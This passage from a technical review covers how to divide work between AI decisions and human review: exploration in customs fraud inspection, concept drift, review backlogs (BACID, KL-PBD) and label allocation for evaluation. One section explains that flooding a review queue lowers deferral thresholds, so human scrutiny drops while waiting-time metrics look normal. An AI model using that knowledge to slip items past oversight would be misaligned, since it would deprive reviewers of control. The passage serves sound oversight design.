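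Using every inspection for exploration worked badly. Purely random inspection raised 11.1% of attainable revenue in T, about what you would expect from checking a tenth of the goods. Elaborate methods, which look for declarations that are uncertain, varied and potentially lucrative, did much better. The best of them raised 49.5% in T, well above pure exploitation, and about 52% in N, compared with 83% for pure exploitation. Within the 90/10 mix, the elaborate methods beat random choice by at most one percentage point. Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple exploration method.

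The best share of review to give to exploration varied by country. After 120 weeks, it was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. Exploration also needs time to improve results. On one year of artificial declarations, exploitation alone raised 30.3%, while combining it with random exploration raised 29.1%.

Because this test replayed past data, importers could not react to the policy. They had also filed these declarations when officers inspected almost everything. If a country cut inspection to 10%, fraud might rise or move to importers the model rates as low-risk, and such deliberate evasion could change the best share for exploration. The gains in M and N are also too small to be strong evidence. The collapse in T is stronger evidence, and Kim and colleagues report that drift was also a serious problem when they piloted DATE in live use. Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018) similarly argue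 in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams Using Contextual Bandits and Decision Trees* that investigators who check only the most suspicious transactions cannot keep up with changes in behaviour.

### ADAPT: changing the exploration share over time

A customs office cannot use future data to work out what share of its reviews should go to exploration. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called ADAPT that adjusts the share over time.

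1. ADAPT compares the new declarations with those from the past four weeks and computes a drift score between 0 and 1. The score is based on the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of data points into the other.
2. Out of 21 possible exploration shares (0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%), it keeps those within 25 percentage points of the drift score. A score of 0.3 leaves the shares from 5% to 55%.
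3. It draws one of these at random, favouring shares that have worked well before.
4. After the inspections, it compares the proportion that found fraud with a weighted average of past results, in which recent results count most, and updates its preference for the share it used.

Mai and colleagues tested ADAPT on the same kind of replay, adding a fourth country, C. They used a different fraud model and random exploration, and inspected 10% of declarations in every country except M, where they inspected 2%. The table shows average revenue over the whole period, again as a percentage of attainable revenue. The best fixed share is the one that did best in the final six months, which nobody could have known in advance.

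| Country | Best fixed exploration share | Revenue with that share | Revenue with ADAPT | Revenue with exploitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 27.8% | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| T | 10% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| M | 0% | 61.9% | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| N | 0% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% |

ADAPT roughly matched the best fixed share in the two countries with strong drift, and lost three to six percentage points in the two that needed no exploration. Exploring too little in T led to a much larger loss, about 30 points. An organisation that doesn't know how fast its items are changing therefore has good reason to explore somewhat more than seems necessary. In the last six months of the T data, however, ADAPT raised only 56.5%, against 64.4% for the fixed 10% share.

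Exploration helped most with importers the system had not seen before. In T, ADAPT secured 13.2% of the attainable revenue from their declarations, while pure exploitation secured 1.1%.

Most of ADAPT's success comes from the drift score. Using the score directly as the exploration share worked almost as well in N, at 70.8% of revenue. Learning from past performance alone reached only 47.9%. With 21 shares to try and about 260 weeks of data, each share gets about a dozen trials, probably too few to tell the shares apart. However, the score is a crude guide to how much exploration a country needs. It settled at around 0.2 in both N and C, although the best share was zero in N and 20% in C.

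### Harmful and harmless drift

The drift score can mislead because it measures change in the items, while routing should depend on whether the AI's accuracy has changed. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between an item's features and its correct answer. A shop might get many more orders from a new region without any change in what fraud looks like. Fraudsters might also switch to a type of purchase that used to be safe, while the shop's orders look the same as before.

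*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) notes that monitoring the inputs cannot separate harmful from harmless drift when the correct answers are unknown. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes a data set in which the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% and then rose to 3.75% across successive periods, yet a classifier trained on earlier data showed no significant loss of performance. A change in the inputs is therefore a good reason to review more items for a while, but only the reviews can show whether the AI has become less accurate.

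### Discounting and sliding windows

A policy can cope with drift by giving old reviews less weight. With a discount factor *g* slightly below 1, a review made *k* items ago has weight *g* to the power *k*. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − *g*), so the policy has an effective memory of about that many items, which is 100 if *g* is 0.99 and 10,000 if *g* is 0.9999. A sliding window instead gives equal weight to all reviews from a fixed number of recent items and ignores older ones.

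With discounting, a cautious policy that has handed a category to the AI eventually brings human reviewers back. Items the AI decides alone add no evidence, and earlier reviews keep losing weight, so the lower bound on the AI's accuracy falls below 80%. In the long run, new reviews must replace evidence as fast as it fades. A policy that needs *n* reviews' worth of evidence to trust the AI therefore has to review a share of about *n*(1 − *g*) of all items.

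The table applies this formula to the running example, with the review numbers calculated earlier for 10,000 items.

| AI accuracy | Reviews needed | Share reviewed, memory of 1,000 items | Share reviewed, memory of 10,000 items | Share reviewed, memory of 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 122 | 12% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 312 | 31% | 3.1% | 0.31% |
| 85% | 1,364 | All | 14% | 1.4% |

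A policy that relies on a 90% accurate AI and has a memory of 10,000 items would usually detect a drop to 70% accuracy within a few hundred items, instead of losing 1 per item indefinitely.

Discounting old results does not help a greedy policy when feedback comes only from reviewed items. If the AI was right on 18 of 20 reviewed items and no more are reviewed, discounting shrinks both counts at the same rate, so the estimated accuracy stays at 90%. Discounting helps only if the policy responds to the growing uncertainty in that estimate.

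*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies options whose payoffs stay constant for a while and then change abruptly. Its upper limit on the number of wrong choices, for a policy that discounts older results, has two parts. One grows as the policy's memory gets shorter, because the policy has to keep re-estimating the payoffs. The other grows as the memory gets longer, because the policy needs roughly one memory length to recover after each change. The memory length that best balances the two is proportional to the square root of the average number of items between changes.

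*Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) uses a version of this rule that sets the memory at four times that square root when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The memory should be about 2,000 items if a change comes every 250,000 items, and about 200 if one comes every 2,500. A memory of 200 is too short to hold the 312 reviews needed to trust a 90% accurate AI, so people would review everything. An organisation facing change this often would have to accept weaker evidence or pool its data across categories.

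When payoffs drift gradually, *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets the memory length from the total amount that payoffs move. With two options, 10,000 items and ten shifts of 0.1 each, its formula gives a memory of about 585 items. All these rules assume that each choice reveals its payoff, so they are only rough guides under selective feedback. They also require an advance estimate of how much will change.

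Garivier and Moulines also proved that no policy can guarantee regret below the order of √*T* over *T* items when payoffs may change abruptly. They showed that a policy with logarithmic regret in stable conditions does worse, with regret of at least the order of *T*/log *T* after a change. For 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 100 and 1,090. Such a policy keeps regret low in stable conditions by rarely checking the option it has rejected, which is also why it misses the change.

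Some working systems already discount old data. *FraudFox* (2026) describes one that detects fraud in online retail and uses exponential decay to follow fraudsters' changing tactics. Meta also discounts old data in content moderation.

### Change detection and restarts

Discounting is what *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) calls a passive approach, because it updates constantly whether or not anything has changed. An active approach tests for a change and, if it finds one, discards the outdated data and starts learning again. The active approach keeps all the evidence during stable periods, but it needs a steady supply of reviewed items to test.

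In the running example, suppose the organisation randomly audits a share *r* of the items that the AI decides, and watches for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%. A standard sequential test, set to give no more than about one false alarm per 1,000 audits, needs about log(1,000)/kl(0.7, 0.9) = 6.9/0.154, or 45 audits, to detect the fall. At *r* = 1%, reaching 45 audits takes 4,500 items, and the undetected errors cost 4,500. At *r* = 5%, it takes 900 items, and the undetected errors cost 900.

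While the AI is 90% accurate, each audit costs 1 more than leaving the item to the AI. If accuracy falls once every *L* items and a share *r* of items is audited, auditing costs about *rL* over those *L* items and late detection costs about 45/*r*. The total is lowest when *r* = √(45/*L*).

| Items between changes | Best audit rate | Cost of audits and late detection per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
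| 10,000 | 6.7% | 134 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 42 |
| 1 million | 0.67% | 13 |

So a hundredfold increase in stability cuts the best audit rate by a factor of ten. The best rate also depends on the damage done by an undetected fall, and would double if that damage were four times as large per item.

These figures leave out false alarms. At 100,000 items between changes, the organisation would do about 2,100 audits and could expect about two false alarms. If it restarted completely after each one, people would need to do another 312 reviews before trusting the AI again. It would take less work to review more items first and restart only if they confirm the fall. Restarts can also discard useful knowledge. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters sometimes retry old attempts to see whether the system still catches them.

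Local drift is much harder to find. If accuracy falls in only one of 50 equally common categories, it takes 50 times as many items overall to collect 45 audits from that category. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, found that all detection methods can identify when a change happened but very few can identify where. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar address this by splitting a small checking budget between cases similar to those where the model has made large errors and regions of the data that nobody has checked recently. A region's chance of selection rises with the time since its last check. Control charts track the errors and trigger a diagnosis or a model update when the errors exceed a limit. The method is designed for numerical predictions, and its real-world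 test used UK electricity prices, so its value for routing reviews is untested.

### Experts whose availability and reliability vary

Human reviewers also change, since they work shifts, get tired, and improve with practice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil et al.) treats each possible answer and each available expert as a separate action. Its policy scores every action using the item's features. It usually takes the highest-scoring action, but with a small probability it picks at random from the actions available at that moment. It then receives feedback only on whether the chosen action was right, and updates the scores.

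In the version with regret of order *T* to the power 2/3, the probability of a random pick at item *t* is *t* to the power −1/3, capped at one half. This probability is 10% at the 1,000th item and 1% at the millionth, and it produces about 700 random picks in the first 10,000 items. Some of these picks give an arbitrary answer instead of consulting a human. A content moderation system could hardly remove or keep posts at random to learn, so it would have to limit exploration to human review.

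The faster rate, of order √*T*, requires a single action to have nearly all of the total score on every item, at least 99% if there are 10,000 items. An item that both the classifier and a person would probably get right breaks this condition. Montreuil and colleagues do not claim that their experimental data meet it.

Their hardest experiment used 100,000 news stories in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert started out perfect on two categories and guessed on the others, and the categories they knew gradually changed. The experts' availability started at 70% and varied at random. The policy kept choosing experts who were accurate on the stories it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose while the experts changed.

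A second experiment used photographs with added random noise and labels from real people, whose answers the researchers had made less reliable. The policy reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a simpler rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. But the experts' skills and availability did not change during this test. The policy also consulted an expert on about 95% of the images, compared with 55% for the simpler rule, and the fee for each consultation was only 5% of the cost of an error. If the fee had been 20%, as in the running example, the same decisions would have cost about 0.54 per image, more than the simpler rule's 0.50, although the policy would presumably have learned to consult less.

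The theory also protects less against drift than the experiments might suggest. It compares the policy with the best single scoring rule for the whole period, whereas Garivier and Moulines compare theirs with the best option at each moment. If no single rule works well throughout, a policy can match the best one and still perform poorly. Since the exploration rate keeps falling, the policy may also take much longer to discover a change late in the stream than an early one.

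### Estimating the error rate when review is uneven

An adaptive policy reviews some items far more often than others, so the error rate among reviewed items is a poor estimate of the error rate overall. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. The organisation records each item's probability of review when the policy makes its choice, then counts each error found as 1 divided by that probability.

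Suppose the AI handles 1,000 items and is confident about 900 of them. People review each of those 900 with a probability of 5%, and each of the other 100 with a probability of 50%.

| Group | Items | Probability of review | Items reviewed | Errors found | Weight per error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 900 | 5% | 45 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Not confident | 100 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
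| Total | 1,000 | | 95 | 22 | | 80 |

The raw error rate is 22/95, or 23%, which would put the AI's accuracy below the 80% threshold. The weighted estimate is 80/1,000, or 8%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. An error with a 5% chance of review turns up one time in 20 and then counts as 20 errors, so on average it counts once.

If people never review the confident group, the method fails because no weight can make up for errors that have no chance of being found. The estimate would be 40/1,000, or 4%, whether the AI was right on all 900 confident items or wrong on all of them, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%.

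Very low review probabilities leave the estimate unbiased but make it erratic, a milder problem that minimum audit rates prevent. In the example, the estimate's standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. It would rise to about 6.3 points if people reviewed only 1% of the confident items, because each error found there would count as 100.

The requirement also affects the choice of exploration method. The lower-bound policy gives each item a review probability of either zero or one, so it needs added random audits before anyone can use its data this way. Thompson sampling provides probabilities between zero and one, but they become tiny once the AI has a good record. In the customs example, a policy that inspects the most suspicious 9% of declarations and a random 1% gives each declaration outside the top 9% a known 1 in 91 chance of inspection. The elaborate exploration methods raised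 at most one percentage point more revenue than this policy, and their selection probabilities are much harder to calculate.

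## How does a backlog of human reviews change the policy?

The cost rule assigns a fixed cost to each review and assumes that a reviewer is available. When reviewers are busy, a deferred item has to wait, and so do the items deferred after it. Each deferral then determines who judges the item, provides information about the AI's accuracy, and adds to the queue.

The queue also determines when verdicts arrive. Suppose one item arrives each round, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each round. If the policy defers every item, about 50 items are waiting after 100 rounds, and the next one gets its verdict about 100 rounds later. If the policy defers 30% of items, the average wait is two and a half rounds. Once the reviewer is never idle, deferring more items delays verdicts without producing more of them. Most research on delayed feedback assumes that the delay does not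 depend on the policy's choices, so its methods do not apply directly here.

### BACID: avoided loss against congestion

Lykouris and Weng model a platform where at most one post arrives per period. The AI can identify the post's type, such as text or video, but only a reviewer can determine how harmful the post is. A wrong verdict does damage in every period of the post's lifetime until a reviewer reverses it.

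Leaving every decision to the AI and sending every post to human review both do badly in this model. Suppose a post arrives every period, the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period, and an unreviewed post causes an average loss of 5,000 over its lifetime. If the AI decides everything, the loss per period is 2,500 more than under an ideal policy that reviews half the posts without delay. If people review everything, the queue keeps growing until most verdicts come too late to matter, and the extra loss is at least 833 per period. Both figures rise in proportion to the lifetime of a post.

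Their algorithm BACID (balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay) admits a post of type *k* to the review queue if

*β* · *r*ₖ · *ℓ*ₖ ≥ *Q*ₖ.

Here *r*ₖ is the expected loss per period if the AI's verdict stands, *ℓ*ₖ is the post's lifetime in periods, and *Q*ₖ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The product *r*ₖ*ℓ*ₖ is the loss that an immediate review would avoid, and *Q*ₖ represents the delay that one more post would cause. The factor *β* = 1/√(*Kℓ*) converts one into the other, where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* is the longest lifetime. A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

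In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, a wrong verdict adds a loss of 1 per period. Text posts last 10,000 periods and are harmful half the time, so a review avoids an expected loss of 5,000. Videos last 1,000 periods and are harmful 95% of the time, so if the AI removes every video, a review avoids an expected loss of only 50. With two types, *β* is about 0.0071. BACID therefore admits text posts as long as no more than 35 are waiting, and admits a video only if no other video is waiting.

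Regret here is the average extra loss per period compared with a benchmark that has the same reviewing capacity and knows how harmful each type tends to be, but whose posts never wait. BACID's regret is of the order of √(*Kℓ*) when arrivals and staffing are steady, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how long surges and quiet spells take to balance out. Lykouris and Weng also proved that no fixed deterministic rule can do better than the order of √*ℓ* in every case. For one type of post with a lifetime of 10,000, both bounds are 100, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for the two simple policies.

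In a second simulation, staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. BACID, which was given the harm distributions in advance, had a regret close to zero for every lifetime from 50 to 500. The regret of the other policies generally grew in line with the lifetime. One of them adjusted admissions to expected arrivals and the number of reviewers on duty, but not to the actual queue. It still did much worse than BACID, so a good staffing forecast does not replace tracking the backlog.

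### What a label is worth to later decisions

Lykouris and Weng show that putting an optimistic estimate of the benefit of review into BACID's rule can fail when the platform does not know how harmful each type is. The same approach works in many other problems with limited resources.

In the simulation with texts and videos, only text posts arrive for the first 5,000 periods. After that, a text post arrives in 60% of periods and a video in 40%. One reviewer finishes a review in half of all periods, so text posts alone exceed capacity, and about 36 or more are always waiting. The most optimistic estimate of the loss avoided by reviewing a video is 1,000, so the policy lets at most eight videos into the queue. Since the reviewer serves the longer queue, no video ever gets a review. Without any data on videos, the AI keeps them all up, although 95% are harmful.

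The optimistic rule is short-sighted because it values a review only by the loss avoided on that post. By that measure, a text review is always worth more than a video review. But a few video reviews would teach the AI to remove videos, cutting the expected loss on each later video from 950 to 50. About 38,000 videos arrive during the simulation, so this would reduce the total loss by about 34 million, as much as nearly 7,000 text reviews would.

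The remedy, an algorithm called OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds at most one post. A post qualifies for this label-driven queue if the confidence bounds for its type don't yet show whether the AI should keep or remove such posts. The next free reviewer must take that post first, a rule Lykouris and Weng call forced scheduling. With their bounds, about 85 reviews would be enough to decide how the AI should treat videos, which would then stop qualifying. In the simulation, OLBACID's early reviews showed that videos were mostly harmful, while the optimistic version reviewed no videos. The gap between the two was largest for videos with medium lifetimes, because mistakes on very short-lived videos matter little and even the optimistic version admits enough long-lived videos for some to be reviewed.

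A platform could instead set aside some reviewers only for labelling. Lykouris and Weng object that this wastes those reviewers' time when labels are not needed and cannot adjust to changes in the incoming content.

OLBACID's regret has the same √(*Kℓ*) term as BACID's, plus extra regret from learning that shrinks as the number of periods grows. With few types, it reaches the best possible rate after about *ℓ* to the power 1.5 periods, which is a million periods for a lifetime of 10,000. A third version, COLBACID, is for platforms with too many types to track separately. It groups types that take about equally long to review and measures congestion by group. It also assumes that expected harm is a weighted sum of a post's features, so a label for one type improves the estimates for others. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of types, but in the worst case its regret grows as *ℓ* to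 the power 2/3, which is about 464 for a lifetime of 10,000.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

Saketos and colleagues study a simpler queue in which they can calculate the best policy exactly. In each round, an item may arrive with an AI answer and a confidence level, and the policy accepts the answer or defers the item. Humans then review a random number of the waiting items. The policy incurs a cost for each wrong answer it accepts, a cost for each review, and a holding cost for every round that an item waits. If the queue is full, the policy must accept the AI's answer.

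The best policy defers an item to a human when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, *M*. *M* is the review fee plus the expected rise in all later costs from having one more item in the queue. If an error costs *E*, the policy defers when the AI's probability of being correct is below a threshold of 1 − *M*/*E*. Saketos and colleagues proved that *M* never falls as the queue gets longer, so a longer backlog never raises the threshold.

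Finding *M* usually means working backwards from the last round, because an item deferred now may delay later ones. The calculation for the last round is short because no more items will come. The running example has an error cost of 10 and a review cost of 2. Here it also has a holding cost of 0.2 per round and a 50% chance that one review is completed each round.

If *n* items are already waiting, a newly deferred item is number *n* + 1 in line. Each review takes two rounds on average, so the new item's verdict takes 2(*n* + 1) rounds. Holding charges start only in the following round, which leaves 2*n* + 1 rounds to pay for. The threshold is therefore

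1 − [2 + 0.2(2*n* + 1)]/10,

which is 78% for an empty queue and drops by four percentage points for each item waiting.

| Items waiting | Expected holding cost | Total cost of deferral | Deferral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 78% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 62% |
| 9 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 42% |
| 14 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 22% |
| 20 | 8.2 | 10.2 | No deferral |

When nine items are waiting, an item stays with the AI even if the AI is right only half the time. When 20 are waiting, a review carries a larger penalty than an error that is sure to happen. With these penalties, 78% is also the highest threshold the best policy uses in any round.

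### Learning the AI's accuracy while managing the queue

KL-PBD, Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, calculates the best policy as if the AI's unknown accuracies were equal to the lower confidence bounds described earlier. Items in the queue don't affect these bounds until their reviews are complete.

If the AI looks unreliable everywhere, many later items seem to need review, so keeping reviewers free for them looks more valuable. Pessimism about the AI can therefore lead KL-PBD to leave an item to the AI that a fully informed policy would defer to a human. Proving that such mistakes stay limited was a main difficulty in the analysis.

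With *K* confidence levels and *T* rounds, regret still grows at the same rates as in the case without waiting, *K* log *T* and roughly √(*KT*), because the number of missing labels can never exceed the queue's capacity. The fully informed policy here has the same queue as the learner, unlike Lykouris and Weng's benchmark, so regret measures only the loss from not knowing the AI's accuracy.

The guarantees on regret are much looser than the experimental results. With the settings of the main experiments, one term alone in the upper bound is about 5,400, while KL-PBD's measured regret was between 100 and 452.

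### Experiments with Qwen models

Saketos and colleagues drew questions at random from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exams). Small open-weight Qwen models answered them. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The queue held up to eight questions, and a review finished in 35% of rounds.

The table shows average regret over 100,000 questions. The variant of KL-PBD uses a less strict confidence bound. The next policy treats the AI's confidence score as its true accuracy but manages the queue in the same way. The last policy learns the AI's accuracy but ignores the queue unless it is full.

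| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD variant | Trusts the score | Ignores the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 256 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 232 | 7,647 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,579 | 7,611 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 146 | 4,655 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 529 | 23,600 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 1,501 | 21,835 |

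Ignoring the queue worked acceptably only for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time and few questions needed review. On two of the mathematics tests, trusting the score led to lower regret over 100,000 questions than learning with standard KL-PBD, because the score was a good guide to accuracy. On the medical questions, scores below full agreement were almost unrelated to accuracy, so trusting them led to high regret. The regret from trusting the score also grows in proportion to the number of questions, whereas KL-PBD's regret grew by a factor of at most 4.4 when the number rose from 10,000 to 100,000.

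A further test varied the speed of review, using Qwen3-4B on 50,000 medical questions.

| Chance of completing a review per round | Regret of KL-PBD | Regret when ignoring the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 10,060 |
| 35% | 84 | 5,485 |
| 50% | 70 | 2,680 |
| 70% | 81 | 1,754 |
| 100% | 113 | 158 |

When every review was immediate, as in the medical test described earlier, the two policies differed only in how strict their confidence bounds were. At the slowest review speed, policies that didn't account for the queue kept it full about half the time. While it was full, the AI had to answer every new task itself, even when its answer was doubtful.

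### Less scrutiny during a flood

If the threshold falls as the backlog grows, a surge in items makes each one less likely to go to a person. In the last-round example, an item with 60% AI accuracy goes to a person if four items are waiting but not if five are. Anyone who can submit many items at once therefore has some control over what people check.

The queue's length may not reflect the loss of scrutiny. Saketos and colleagues ran KL-PBD on artificial data where the AI alone was right 68% of the time, and they counted every deferred item as correct.

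| Chance of completing a review per round | Average deferral threshold | Final answers correct | Average queue length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 0 |
| 80% | 76.3% | 96.0% | 0.37 |
| 60% | 65.8% | 90.7% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 51.3% | 84.5% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 26.6% | 77.1% | 0.74 |

As reviewers slowed down, the policy left more items to the AI. This kept the average queue below one item, but accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. An organisation that monitored only waiting times would see little wrong, so it also needs to track the threshold and the error rate on items left to the AI.

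Congestion also slows learning. In another test on the same data, raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the number of completed reviews in 50,000 rounds from about 25,000 to 11,000. A surge of unfamiliar items could therefore reduce the evidence about the AI when the organisation most needs it. OLBACID's label-driven queue offers some protection, because reviewers take its one post first, however long the main queue is.

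Reviewers may also look less closely at the items they do receive. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI draft and checks it properly only if an error seems likely enough. As congestion rises in the model, an error must seem more likely to prompt a proper check, because time spent on one draft delays the rest. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal if volume stays above capacity, and that the remedy is to limit how much enters review. Using an AI to choose what enters reintroduces its errors, while having people choose uses up the time that the limit was meant to save.

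*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, uses a standard queueing formula to show that waiting times rise faster and faster as reviewers approach full capacity. If one reviewer can handle ten items an hour on average, the average wait is 24 minutes when eight items arrive per hour and 114 minutes when 9.5 do. Near full capacity, adding staff or deferring fewer items can therefore shorten waits a great deal, and an organisation has to set its deferral rule and its staffing together. If an agent's action can be undone for only an hour, a review that starts after two hours is too late to undo it.

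In both queueing models, the AI's decision stands when human reviewers are too busy. That works for a post that a moderator can remove later. If an action is irreversible, it may be better to block it until a reviewer is free, but neither model includes that option.

### Testing the assumptions

Both models assume reviewers are always right. If reviewers are right only 90% of the time, the last-round threshold with nine items waiting drops from 42% to 32%. Their accuracy may also depend on workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can turn out worse because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous action needs. Its evidence comes from modelling tired reviewers, not experiments with people. If the effect is real, a long queue does harm even before any item has waited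 too long, and the policy also learns from tired reviewers' mistakes.

The costs must also be known, and the holding cost is the hardest to estimate. In the last-round example, doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the threshold only from 78% to 76% when the queue is empty, but from 42% to 4% when nine items are waiting, which nearly ends human review. Saketos and colleagues also charge the same holding cost for every item. Lykouris and Weng tie the cost of waiting to the harm a wrong verdict does in the meantime, which is more realistic, but they need to know each post's lifetime and assume that its harm per period stays constant.

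KL-PBD depends more on stable arrivals. Its analysis assumes that the mix of items and the speed of review follow fixed distributions. The experiments also sampled questions from a fixed distribution, so they did not test a sudden surge. Lykouris and Weng allow arrivals and staffing to change over time, but they assume that the harmfulness of each type of content stays fixed, which would not hold if the content drifted.

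Real reviewers also work in shifts, so someone who is available now will probably be available in the next minute too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies several agents sharing one human, assumes that availability is independent over time and lists this as a limitation. With shifts, it would help to have the most valuable questions ready when a session starts. The paper also finds that letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved makes them ask more often but lowers total cost. The two models above keep a deferred item in the queue until someone reviews it, so they may overstate the congestion that a deferral causes when items can resolve themselves.

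## How should human labels be divided when the aim is to evaluate or train a model?

In the settings described so far, a review is meant to produce a correct verdict on the item. Organisations also collect human verdicts, or labels, to estimate how well a model performs or to build a training set. A single verdict then matters only for how it affects the estimate or the trained model, so the cost rule no longer determines which items people should review.

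An estimate, such as an average rating, needs many human labels only where the AI judge's errors vary unpredictably. Suppose the judge rates every answer exactly one point too high. Its ratings would all be wrong as final verdicts, but a handful of human labels would reveal the error, and subtracting one point would give the right average.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general way to make this correction. An AI labels a large set of items, people label a random sample of them, and the average difference between the human and AI labels in that sample is used to correct the AI's overall average.

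Suppose a company wants to know what share of 10,000 chatbot answers is acceptable. An AI judge accepts 85% of them. People label 200 answers drawn at random and accept 160, or 80%. The judge accepts 172 of the same 200, or 86%, which is six percentage points too high. Subtracting those six points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 79%.

The corrected estimate is also more precise than one based on the human labels alone. With only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 200 answers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, which would take about 330 human labels to reach without the AI. Leaving out the correction is risky however many AI labels there are. In all the applications that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tried, confidence intervals based on uncorrected AI predictions missed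 the true value.

If the AI's labels are nearly random, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the AI's labels a weight λ. The estimate becomes

average human label + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average on the human-labelled items).

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the AI is biased, because the same bias is in both AI averages and cancels out. The best λ is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels. In the chatbot example, λ is 0.76, which gives an estimate of 79.2% with a standard error of 2.1 points.

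### The Neyman rule

An organisation often needs many such estimates, such as one for each product or type of question. Each of these estimation tasks has a residual variance *A*, which is the variance of the difference between the human label and λ times the AI label. *A* is small when the AI labels closely track the human labels. With *n* human labels and a very large number of AI labels, the variance of the estimate is *A*/*n*.

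The best division of a fixed budget follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each task should get human labels in proportion to

√(importance × residual variance / cost per label).

Suppose an organisation has 700 labels for two equally important tasks with residual variances of 0.04 and 0.25, and all labels cost the same. The square roots of the variances are 0.2 and 0.5, so the rule assigns 200 labels to the first task and 500 to the second.

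| Division of 700 labels | First task | Second task | Total variance of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 350 | 350 | 0.00083 |
| In proportion to residual variance | 97 | 603 | 0.00083 |
| Neyman rule | 200 | 500 | 0.00070 |

The even split produces about 18% more total variance than the Neyman rule. Dividing labels in proportion to the variance, rather than its square root, overcorrects and does no better than the even split.

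The square root comes from diminishing returns. One more label reduces a task's variance by about *A*/*n*². With 350 labels on each task, an extra label reduces variance more than six times as much on the second task as on the first. With 200 on the first and 500 on the second, the reductions are equal, so moving labels between the tasks gains nothing. If the second task needed specialists who cost four times as much per label, the best ratio of second-task to first-task labels would fall from 5:2 to 5:4.

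### Learning which tasks need more labels

The residual variances are unknown before people have labelled anything. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a policy that estimates them while it allocates the labelling budget.

1. People label a few items from every task.
2. For each task, the policy estimates λ and the residual variance, and calculates an upper confidence bound on that variance.
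3. It multiplies the bound by the task's importance and divides by the cost per label and by *n*². The result is an optimistic estimate of what the next label is worth per unit of cost.
4. The task with the highest value gets the next label, and the policy updates its estimates for that task.

The upper bound protects against a version of the greedy trap, in which a few early labels that happen to agree with the AI make a difficult task look easy.

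Ye and colleagues tested the policy on a survey of more than 2,000 Americans. They used 68 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reasoning, economic choices and politics, with between 651 and 2,058 respondents per question. GPT-4o had answered the same questions for each respondent, working from that person's profile. The AI's usefulness varied widely. The best λ ranged from 0 to 0.72, and for 38% of the questions the AI's answers did not reduce the variance.

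The table compares each policy with an ideal one that is given the residual variances from the start. Each figure is the proportional increase in total variance over the ideal, which is roughly the share of extra labels the policy would need to match it. After a few initial labels per question, the pilot-study policy spends 30% of the budget evenly and then applies the Neyman rule to the resulting estimates.

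| Total human labels | Confidence-bound policy | Epsilon-greedy | Even split | Pilot study first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5% | 19.8% | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 19.7% |
| 1,500 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| 2,000 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 10.3% | 9.9% |

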